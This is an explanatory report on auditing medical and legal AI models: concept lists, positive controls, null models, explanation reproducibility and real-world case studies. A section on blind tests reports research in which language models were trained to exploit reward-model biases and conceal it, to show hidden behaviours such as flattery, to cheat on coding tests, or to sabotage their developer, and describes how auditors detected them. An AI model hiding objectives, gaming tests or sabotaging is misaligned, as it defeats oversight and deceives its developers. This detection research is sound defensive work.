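NIST's *Measure*, a set of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, advises organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document any they won't or can't measure, with reasons. NIST also recommends continuing to track risks that have no good measure yet, in text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.2*. For each untested concept, an audit should record its definition, who proposed it, the estimates of p and h, and what prevents a test. It should also record what would make a test possible, who is responsible for getting it, and what precaution applies until then. In the interpreter example, the hospital could start recording who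 needs an interpreter, have a clinician review those patients' scores in the meantime, and set a date to estimate d again.

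## Checking that the audit can detect each concept on the list

A clean audit result is weak evidence that a fault is absent if the method would probably have missed it. In the invented melanoma example, a clean test for skin markings cut the chance of a fault from 40% to about 6% because d, the chance of detecting such a fault, was 0.9. If d had been 0.2, the chance would have fallen only to 35%.

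An auditor can measure d by trying the method on models whose faults are already known:

1. Build positive controls, which are models known to rely on the concept. For surgical ink, the auditor can train a classifier to detect ink instead of melanoma, then check that the method reports ink.
2. Build null models, which have nothing to find. One way is to shuffle the "melanoma" and "benign" labels at random before training. The results show what the method reports when the model has learned nothing about melanoma.
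3. Write down the pass rule before running the test.
4. Report every result, including failures. If a concept's positive controls fail, the audit hasn't tested that concept.

Null models are necessary because many methods give plausible results for networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, it picked out parts of the brain that seemed to respond. Similarly, a probe could partly sort film reviews into positive and negative using the activations of a language model with random weights. Some null models can be made by randomly changing part of the network, without retraining it. With twenty null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(20 + 1), which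 is just below 0.05.

### A test on melanoma classifiers

Rahman and colleagues tested a concept audit by using their image generator to edit each of the seven checklist structures. After running the audit, they added an analysis to check whether each edit had worked, using a separate network to score the generated images. For four of the concepts (pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures), the concept's own edit raised its score more than any other edit did. The edits for blue-whitish veil, streaks, and dots and globules failed this check. The check was lenient because an edit could pass and still change other concepts, as the pigmentation edit did.

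The researchers first tested the audit with positive controls for pigmentation and blue-whitish veil. They trained a classifier for each concept to separate the quarter of the images that scored highest for it from the quarter that scored lowest. Their preset rule required the matching edit to cause the largest significant rise in the classifier's score from at least three of four starting points. The pigmentation control passed from all four, but the veil control failed from all four, so the audit was invalid under that rule.

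The control was faulty because veil is so rare. Only 41 of 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more for it, so most of the "high" group had little or no veil either. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures. The classifier had apparently learned to respond to blood vessels and other structures that tend to accompany veil, and the audit detected this. TCAV passed the same control because its example images came from the same labels. A badly built control can therefore make a sound method fail while letting through one that relies on the control's own labels.

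For the second attempt, the researchers paired each image that scored high for a concept with one that scored low for it but had the same diagnosis and similar scores for the other six concepts. The pairs differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target concept and by no more than 0.158 in any other. They then trained four classifiers for each of the four concepts with working edits, and all 16 passed.

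However, the same network had labelled both these controls and the generator's training images, so the two sets of labels could share a mistake. The researchers therefore built new controls with labels from a second network. This network was only partly independent, because it had learned from the same expert-labelled photographs as the first. All 12 new controls for three concepts passed. Regression structures counted as not passed because they had only 37 usable pairs and the rule required at least 50.

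TCAV recovered the target in 11 of the 16 original matched controls. It missed all four controls that used a vision transformer (a newer network design) and one other pigmentation control. In the last layers of the other two designs tested, a concept's direction raises the model's score either for every image or for none, so each TCAV run gave exactly 0 or 1. An auditor who chose those layers could mistake a TCAV score of 1 for strong evidence. A ready-made version of TCAV from the software library Captum failed all three matched controls tried.

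| Checklist concept | Its own edit raised it most | Matched controls passed | Passed with second labeller | Passed by TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | Yes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Vascular structures | Yes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Pigmentation | Yes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Regression structures | Yes | 4 of 4 | Too few images | 3 of 4 |
| Blue-whitish veil | No | Not built | Not built | Not tested |
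| Streaks | No | Not built | Not built | Not tested |
| Dots and globules | No | Not built | Not built | Not tested |

### What the shuffled labels revealed

The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels. The audit's statistical test still marked 13% of the responses it checked as positive and significant. The pass rule would have accepted four of the 18 classifiers as pigmentation controls, although none was trained to detect pigmentation. A significant result is therefore not enough, nor is finding that one concept has the largest effect.

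A better measure was the margin by which the target edit beat the others:

margin = (effect of the target edit − largest effect of any other edit) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the classifier's scores on real images. By this measure, all the matched controls for pigment network and vascular structures beat every null classifier, as did seven of the eight for pigmentation. The regression controls had margins close to zero, so their four passes are weak evidence. Rahman and colleagues devised the margin after seeing the results, and another team should confirm it on new classifiers.

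The main finding about real melanoma classifiers still held after the comparison, but by a small margin. In units of s, increasing pigmentation raised the score by 1.01 on average, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.88 for the null classifiers.

Even a perfect record on positive controls probably overstates d. A control is trained only to detect the concept, while a deployed model may rely on it slightly, alongside many other cues. There are also few controls. If the tests are independent, a method that finds a concept only half the time will pass at least three of four controls 31% of the time. But the four controls for each concept shared training images, so they were not independent.

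A method that passes the controls can still give the wrong answer on a real model. A simple regression of each classifier's output on the concept scores recovered the target in all 16 matched controls. But on the real melanoma classifiers, it ranked vascular structures first, even though editing those structures barely changed the classifiers' scores. Correlation between concepts is what usually misleads a regression, and matching had removed most of it from the controls. The edits were also imperfect, since increasing vascular structures reduced other concepts, which hid part of the classifiers' response. An auditor who gets conflicting results should report both.

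The people who choose the concepts may list an important one that can't be tested yet. Blue-whitish veil belongs on any list for a melanoma classifier. But if an auditor used this generator and reported "no response to veil", a clinician could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the sign. The auditor should instead report that the test for veil failed its check, and that a better test would need more images with veil and an edit that changes little else.

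The same procedure could work for a legal model. An auditor could train a copy to decide trade-secret disputes based on whether the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement, using pairs of cases that match on CATO's other 25 factors. Lawyers would need to check the pairs, since cases with these agreements are also more likely to involve other security measures.

### Whether two auditors would agree

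A positive control tests one method with one choice of settings, and another competent auditor might choose differently. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the choice of settings matters for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections that is supposed to account for a particular behaviour. Researchers typically look for one by estimating how much disrupting each connection would impair the behaviour, then keeping the connections with the largest effects.

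Mahale studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections at the level of detail used. The model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a coin to", where the right answer is "Anna". An analyst has to decide, for example, how to disrupt a connection, how to measure the damage and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale drew each option from published work and ran 15,840 combinations. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a claim that a company might put in its Annex IV technical file, such as "the behaviour depends on a few components in the late layers". Just over half the combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold, and the remaining 7,561 each produced a claim.

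The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations, picked at random, give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of combinations, n is the number that give a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. If six of ten auditors say "early layers" and four say "late layers", F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%. In Mahale's study, F was 73.2%. The commonest claim, which attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the combinations. The next, with 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers.

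Agreeing on one setting in advance wouldn't solve the problem. Holding the measure of damage fixed, which made the most difference, still left a flip rate of 59.4%. Dropping the circuit's size from the claim and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced it to 27.1%. The random choice of test sentences hardly mattered, so an auditor who repeated the analysis with new sentences and the same settings would get similar results and miss the disagreement between settings.

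Mahale proposes a standard for deciding whether a claim is fit to file. The company lists every defensible combination of settings, publishes the rule it uses to turn results into claims, and reports the share of combinations that produce the most common claim. With a tolerance of 20%, that share must be at least 80%. None of the versions tested passed, and even the simplest, which had only two possible claims and was meant for people affected by a decision, reached only 72.9%.

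The standard is useful because a regulator can apply it without deciding which settings are correct. But a company could raise the agreement by leaving out settings that lower it, so someone else has to check the list for omissions. Agreement can also be uninformative: among the largest circuits, with 5,000 connections or more, every combination gave the same claim, but random circuits of those sizes also all agreed with one another. The standard would be stronger if it required a comparison with null models.

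These results come from one small model and one task, and a planned repeat on a second model had not yet been run when Mahale reported them in August 2026. The circuits do carry information, since their flip rate was 27.5%, against 42.3% for random circuits of equal size. A concept audit is narrower than a search for circuits, and its flip rate may be much lower, but its results can also be unstable. When Rahman and colleagues ran both their own version of TCAV and Captum's version on the same classifiers, the results for the seven concepts had an average correlation of only 0.41.

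### Whether the same features appear twice

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce a different dictionary of features. A feature for race or ink that appears in one auditor's dictionary may therefore be missing from another's.

The evidence is mixed on how often sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn different features when trained from different random starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared across different random starts. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) reports a share of 21% across three starts in a small model trained on coded health records. One feature in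 that model responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white blood cell count. It was the best single predictor of death, but the researchers warn against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, but each SAE divided it differently.

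Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, studied two large models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionaries reappeared in every larger dictionary they trained. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their features. Features that were active more often were more likely to reappear, which is a problem for auditors looking for a rare concept.

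An auditor can train several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and give priority to features that recur across them. This takes several times as much compute, and a feature that appears in only one SAE may still point to a real problem. Before discarding such a feature, the auditor should label some examples of the corresponding concept and test for it with a probe or an edit that doesn't depend on the SAEs' learned features.

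### When a concept's score carries something else

Concept bottleneck models report a score for each concept on the list, but a score may not measure what its name suggests. Suppose a melanoma model's designers include blue-whitish veil but leave out blood vessels. During training, the model may learn to raise the veil score for images with suspicious vessels, because this improves its answers. If a dermatologist then sees no veil and sets the score to zero, this also removes the information about the vessels, and the model may classify a melanoma as benign.

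This is a case of concept leakage, which, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), makes a model both harder to interpret and harder to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two forms. In task leakage,

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the final answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The score therefore reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, a score reveals more about another concept than it should.

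Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are usually incomplete. If the list lacks "scales", a model restricted to listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. He proposed two conditions under which leakage would be harmless, but later co-wrote *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a model can come as close as you like to meeting both conditions and still make much worse predictions after someone corrects a concept. In the paper's experiments, this harm tended to be greater when the concept list was less complete. The researchers reduced it substantially by penalising the model during training whenever correcting one more concept increased its error.

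Whoever writes the concept list for a bottleneck model also affects whether its scores can be trusted. An auditor can check this by correcting the concepts a few at a time, as a busy doctor would, and recording how often the answer gets worse. Measuring leakage alone can mislead. One of the four designs in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored near zero for both forms of leakage only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

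Auditors can also check whether a concept's score responds to the right evidence. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour and colleagues blacked out patches of 40 retinal photographs and recorded how the scores for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc changed. They also added a date or an NHS logo, which shouldn't affect the explanation. For one image-analysis model, the date barely changed the explanation for the optic disc, but the logo considerably changed the explanation for blood vessels. Reliability varied so much between concepts that an overall score for the model would have been misleading. No clinician checked the results, and they don't show that any concept caused a diagnosis.

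The researchers wanted to include Google's Gemini but dropped it because their repeated queries seemed to trigger Google's usage restrictions. An auditor who needs to submit thousands of altered images should therefore get the provider's written permission first.

### Who can check the method

An audit's method and settings can change its findings as much as the choice of concepts. In the melanoma study, an auditor looking for pigmentation would have found it in all eight matched controls by editing images, but in only two of the four controls on which the researchers tried TCAV. A committee that chooses the concepts but leaves the method to the developer gives up much of its control over the result, because the developer could try several reasonable settings and report only the most favorable result.

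Clinicians and lawyers can check the parts of the audit that depend on their expertise. A dermatologist can judge whether images labelled "veil" show a veil and whether an edited mole looks real, and a lawyer can do the same for edited case facts. Clinicians and lawyers usually can't judge the choice of layer or statistical test. Checking those choices takes a second technical auditor who has access to the activations, doesn't answer to the developer, and chooses settings before seeing the first auditor's results. The developer would need to supply its training recipe so that the auditor can build controls and null models of the same design.

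Someone other than the auditor should also be able to confirm that the pass rule was written before the test. Rahman and colleagues wrote each rule into their code before the run that tested it, and for the later rules they printed a digital fingerprint of the text. As they acknowledge, a fingerprint identifies the text but doesn't prove when someone wrote it. An auditor can easily solve this by sending the rule to the hospital, the court or a public registry before starting the test.

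In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. It took a third paper to show that both were partly right. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failures and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines for professional auditors. Their first suggestions include running every method on null models, using random examples instead of hand-picked ones, and following each probe with an intervention. They warn that passing a checklist could create a false sense of rigour. The platform would work best for open models, because outsiders can't replicate an audit of a closed commercial product.

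For closed products, a regulator or professional body could test the auditors instead. It could keep a set of models, some with known faults and some with none, and ask each auditor to identify the faulty ones. Medical laboratories already take tests of this kind, analysing samples without knowing the right answer. The results would give hospitals and courts a measured d for each concept and method, and show which concepts no auditor can yet detect.

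## What audits have caught and what they have missed

Researchers found most of the well-known faults in medical AI models without a concept list. They usually compared a model's scores with what happened to patients, or examined what the model responded to without deciding in advance what to look for. An exception is the study in which researchers suspected ink from the start and photographed moles with and without it. Someone could have listed several of the other faults beforehand, but that person would often not have been the specialist in the disease.

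### Medical models

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) showed that such networks relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease, so they looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists left and right markers, annotations and image borders among the shortcuts. Developers had often taken the positive and negative images from different sources, so features that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis.

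A radiologist's list of the signs of pneumonia would not have included these cues. A radiographer could have named the markers, and the developers knew they had combined images from different places. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a model at another hospital isn't enough, because a shortcut may work there too.

Once researchers had named the markers, other auditors could easily test for them. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a commercial image generator to erase markers and labels from 200 chest X-rays. The AUC of a pneumonia classifier barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.967, so this classifier probably didn't rely on the markers or labels. When the researchers added a small calcified granuloma, usually a harmless scar, to the normal X-rays, the AUC fell to 0.957.

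They also edited photographs of the retina to add a tessellated pattern, in which the blood vessels behind the retina show through. A mild pattern made little difference to most diagnoses, but a moderate one reduced a classifier's confidence in the correct diagnosis of central serous chorioretinopathy from 0.996 to 0.822. An ophthalmologist could have put this pattern on a list of concepts to audit. The edited photographs looked realistic to an expert, but the edits may also have changed other things, as the pigmentation edit did.

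*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) described a fault that an audit based on a list of internal concepts would probably have missed. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care rather than illness, and health systems spent less on Black patients because those patients had less access to care. Black patients made up 17.7% of those receiving extra help, and correcting the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%.

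The fault lay in the developer's choice to train the algorithm to predict costs. An audit might have passed the algorithm because it relied on past diagnoses and bills, which are sensible inputs for predicting costs. Auditors needed to ask whether cost is a good measure of need, and patients who had put off treatment because they couldn't afford it could have answered that. Any list of concepts to audit should therefore start with the target the model is trained to predict, which providers will at least have to state in the AI Act's technical file.

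The Epic Sepsis Model shows how outcomes can expose a problem without explaining it. The model, from the health-records company Epic, warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 between hospitals, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. For Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, the gap was smaller. Epic had reported 0.73, and the outside studies averaged 0.70.

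The first version of the sepsis model was a regression with fixed weights, so it had no activations to read. An auditor could still have listed concepts for its inputs. A nurse might have suggested "staff have already started treatment", since a model that reacts to antibiotics may only flag cases doctors already suspect. The AUCs can't show whether that was the problem.

A more recent audit did start from a list. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examined an open language model trained on hospital notes. Soetan blanked out a word in sentences from real notes, varied the patient's race and sex, and compared the probabilities the model gave to particular words. "Requested", "agreed" and "declined" were all less probable for Black patients than for white men.

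The model hadn't simply copied this pattern from the notes, where "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 7.8 times for white patients. Of 32 significant differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the notes. But the exact shares are unreliable, because the paper elsewhere reports 17 significant findings, and its statistics for the word "agitated" imply that result came from only about nine sentences.

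Any lawyer would include race and sex among the concepts to audit. A researcher in medical humanities came up with the idea of checking whether a model portrays patients as making their own decisions, which a clinician or an engineer might not have thought of.

### Risk scores and legal models

Most published checks of the tools that courts and prisons use concern simple scoring sheets. US federal prisons use one called PATTERN to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and Congress requires the Justice Department to revalidate it every year. The 2021 review compared predictions with outcomes by race and ethnicity, which are on every list of protected traits. It found that PATTERN overestimated general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners and underestimated violent reoffending for some.

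Tests of commercial legal research tools have mostly looked for wrong answers rather than improper influences. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale reported that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. The companies have had two years to improve these products. The study did not test whether a party's name affected the answers.

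Lawyers would probably want to know whether a model's answer depends on the legal authority it cites. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this in seven open models by swapping the authority and keeping the facts the same. For example, a model read the facts of a human rights case and was asked whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention, on private and family life. It was then asked the same question about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. Each time, it had to name the rule it relied on.

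The researchers ran similar tests on the subject areas of US Supreme Court cases and on clauses in nondisclosure agreements. In a fourth test, they replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and checked whether the model chose a different statement of what the court had decided.

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers, but their verdicts changed much less consistently. The table gives the range across models for the main pair of authorities in each test.

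| What the researchers swapped | Verdicts that changed, full sample | Verdicts that changed where the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Article of the European Convention | 31.0% to 58.6% | 21.4% to 53.3% |
| Subject area of a Supreme Court case | 30.0% to 76.7% | 33.3% to 66.7% |
| Clause in a nondisclosure agreement | 43.3% to 50.0% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| Name of a precedent | 0% to 21.7% | Not tested |

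The last column is the cleaner test because it covers only cases where the correct answers differ, so a model must change its verdict to answer both questions correctly. In the full sample, a state may have violated neither article, and a model that answers "no violation" twice is then right both times.

Even there, a model can fail through ordinary mistakes. If it answers each question correctly with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, its two verdicts will differ with probability

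q² + (1 − q)²

One model, Qwen3-8B, was right in 88.9% of the European cases it answered. At that accuracy, its verdict would be expected to change in about 80% of the cases where the correct answers differed, but it changed in only 48.1%. The comparison is rough, because the 88.9% comes from the full sample and from one of the two articles, but ordinary mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap.

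The samples are too small to rank the models. There were 30 cases for each model and pair of authorities, and the cleaner contract test had 10 to 12 usable contracts. For Qwen3-8B, the 95% confidence interval on the full European sample runs from 15% to 52%.

Some of the changes in verdicts were also noise. Rewording the European question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of verdicts. For two of five models, swapping in a made-up authority changed more verdicts than swapping in the real one. The low figures for precedents may not be a fault, since the rest of the text may have been enough to identify the right answer.

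Sadhu and colleagues also read each model's developing verdict from its activations at the end of every sentence. The models always named the authority before they settled on a verdict. This order doesn't show that the authority influenced the verdict, because the instructions required the models to name one and the readings began only after the first sentence. The main finding came from the swap, a behavioural test that a law firm could run without access to activations. A lawyer who checked only the citation would usually have found it correct.

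### Blind tests with planted faults

Nobody knows every fault a real model has, so researchers have also planted faults and asked auditors to find them without saying what they were.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in image classifiers. In one set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image from a child who hadn't reached puberty. In other sets, they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a classifier as faulty only if adding the cue to other images produced the matching answer more than 85% of the time.

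TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the auditor tested for them, but had difficulty detecting the blur even then. When the planted cue wasn't on the auditor's list, the TCAV scores for the remaining concepts didn't reliably distinguish the faulty classifiers from sound ones. An auditor who tested only clinical concepts would therefore have had no warning from them that the classifier was faulty.

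Heat maps often highlighted the tag even in classifiers that didn't rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) evaluates such methods differently and argues that some may be able to detect shortcuts that nobody has named.

In 2025, Anthropic gave four human teams a language model that had been trained to exploit known biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams found this hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

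Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most useful tools read the model's internals and searched its training data. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agent, so the figures may be too high.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test built from 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, all behavioural, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, such as fragments of text for the audited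 model to continue.

Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. For models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training in hiding it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Where the training in hiding the behaviour was stronger, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but in one group of runs the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with them and 1 of 16 without them. With each of two behavioural tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

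The agent sometimes had the evidence but failed to recognise it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A clinician who saw a feature for orange stickers would face the same difficulty if they didn't know who uses the stickers.

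Planted faults may also be easier to read from activations than faults that arise in normal training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied naturally arising faults by having an AI agent look for surprising behaviour in language models and edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, a model misread a short program in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

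A second agent then tried to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone. The tools' output often described both the cue and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool's output included that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the second agent change activations, so their result isn't evidence against removal tests.

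Internal methods haven't consistently beaten good behavioural tests in these experiments. The 2025 exercise suggests that auditors should ask for training data at least as firmly as for activations. None of the language models tested was a medical or legal product. Internal methods may be more useful for medical scans, because some edits to a scan are impossible.

The edits in Karvonen and colleagues' study are promising for concept lists because the agent proposed the candidate causes itself. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars. A hospital or law firm could have such an agent examine a text model's surprising answers, then ask clinicians or lawyers which of the causes are improper.

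Audits catch obvious faults more easily. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

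### Whether explanations help people notice

An audit is less important if doctors can spot a model's faults themselves. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Only some participants were warned which shortcuts to look for. Without an explanation, the median rating for faulty classifiers was 4. With TCAV scores, the median was 2 among participants who had been warned and 3 among those who hadn't. No other explanation brought the median below 3 in either group.

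People rejected a faulty classifier only when they had both a warning and a test of the named concept. This is good evidence for having a list of concepts to audit, though classifying dog breeds is very different from medical diagnosis.

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. When the predictions came with heat maps, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

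Those explanations were heat maps, so the study can't show how clinicians would react to a plain statement like "this model's pneumonia score rises with age". But a hospital shouldn't count on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model. Written reasons may do no better, since race never appeared in the reasoning of the language model whose advice changed with its race feature.

### Repairs and publication

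The two clearest repairs came after audits compared algorithms' outputs with patients' health. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer of the care-management algorithm on a version that predicted health as well as cost. Black patients had more chronic illness than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced that excess by 84%. This result came from an experiment and doesn't show how many hospitals received a corrected product.

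Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The old and new figures come from different hospitals and methods, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the improvement.

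The new version still produces many false alarms. When a disease is uncommon, a model can have a high AUC even though most of its alerts are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and 15% of the others, it will correctly flag 40 patients and wrongly flag about 143, so fewer than a quarter of its alerts will be right.

Both repairs changed what the model learned to predict. Published cases in which a concept audit led a company to remove a shortcut from a product are much harder to find. Researchers have retrained their own models to ignore chest drains or red skin, but they had the training data and no customers to inform.

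Published audits of deployed products are rare, partly because outsiders often can't get access. Hospitals that test the products they buy have little reason to publish the results. Hundreds of US hospitals use Epic's second sepsis model, but the four-system validation came more than three years after its release.

Nobody can calculate what share of audits find a fault, because no public register records the private audits by companies, hospitals and courts. Researchers also find it easier to publish a striking failure than a clean result, while companies prefer to publish clean results. A hospital choosing a melanoma classifier therefore usually can't find out which concepts anyone has tested, or what happened after an earlier audit found a fault.

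## Dividing authority over the list

The developer now usually chooses the concepts and keeps the results. The choice could instead go to the hospital or court that uses the model, a regulator, an independent auditor, or a mixed body that includes affected people. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| | Developer | Hospital or court | Regulator or standards body | Independent auditor | Mixed body |
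|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the domain | Medium | High | Medium | Low, unless it hires experts | High |
| Knowledge of the model | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low, unless the developer helps |
| Access to the model | Full | Usually outputs only | Full, where the law provides it | What the seller grants | None of its own |
| Conflict of interest | Serious | Moderate, after it has paid | Small | Depends on who pays | Several, but in the open |
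| Accountability | To customers and, after harm, to courts | To patients or the public | To a legislature | To its client | Unclear |
| Legitimacy | Low | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Speed of revision | Days | Weeks | Years | Weeks | A year or more |

### The developer

Developers can act on what they find. If they notice ink in their training images, they can test for ink the same week and retrain the model if necessary. Vaidya reports that groups representing clinicians want developers to be responsible for safety. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports the same position from ATA Action, the advocacy affiliate of the American Telemedicine Association. In practice, giving developers that responsibility would probably let them choose the concepts too.

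Developers profit from a clean result, which is the obvious objection to letting them choose the concepts. Even well-meaning developers may fail to imagine what other people need to know. *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (2025) describes a large experiment in which developers had to explain a model to its users and comply with a policy on explanations. They struggled with both, and more specific policies made little difference. The researchers suggest that participants failed to anticipate the needs of people without technical training. Choosing concepts is a different task, but it also requires anticipating what other people need to know.

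The threat of lawsuits, which defenders of this arrangement can cite as a safeguard, will make developers careful only if injured people can trace the harm to the model. Tracing it may require the test that the developer left out.

### The hospital or court

A hospital knows its own cameras, patients and staff, and it can switch a tool off the day it finds a fault. Teaching hospitals linked to medical schools, known as academic medical centres, have the strongest claim to choose the concepts because they employ doctors, statisticians and engineers. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for the models these centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* explains that he opposes both regulating such models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts told RAPS they support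 the plan.

*Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (UC Health, 2026), from the University of California's health system, discusses regulatory sandboxes, in which companies or hospitals try out a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that states are already setting up sandboxes for healthcare AI while federal regulation stalls. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told Hughes that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that the tools work. A sandbox would be a good place to try out a concept list if the supervisor made access to activations a condition of entry.

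However, an academic centre that audits its own model has the same reasons as any other developer to leave concepts out. Many other hospitals do little checking of any kind, as the 2023 survey showed. Even the centres have trouble keeping up with the law. *Regulatory and Policy Landscape*, a self-published guide for academic centres, describes rules with different dates and definitions, and warns that a compliance checklist will soon be out of date.

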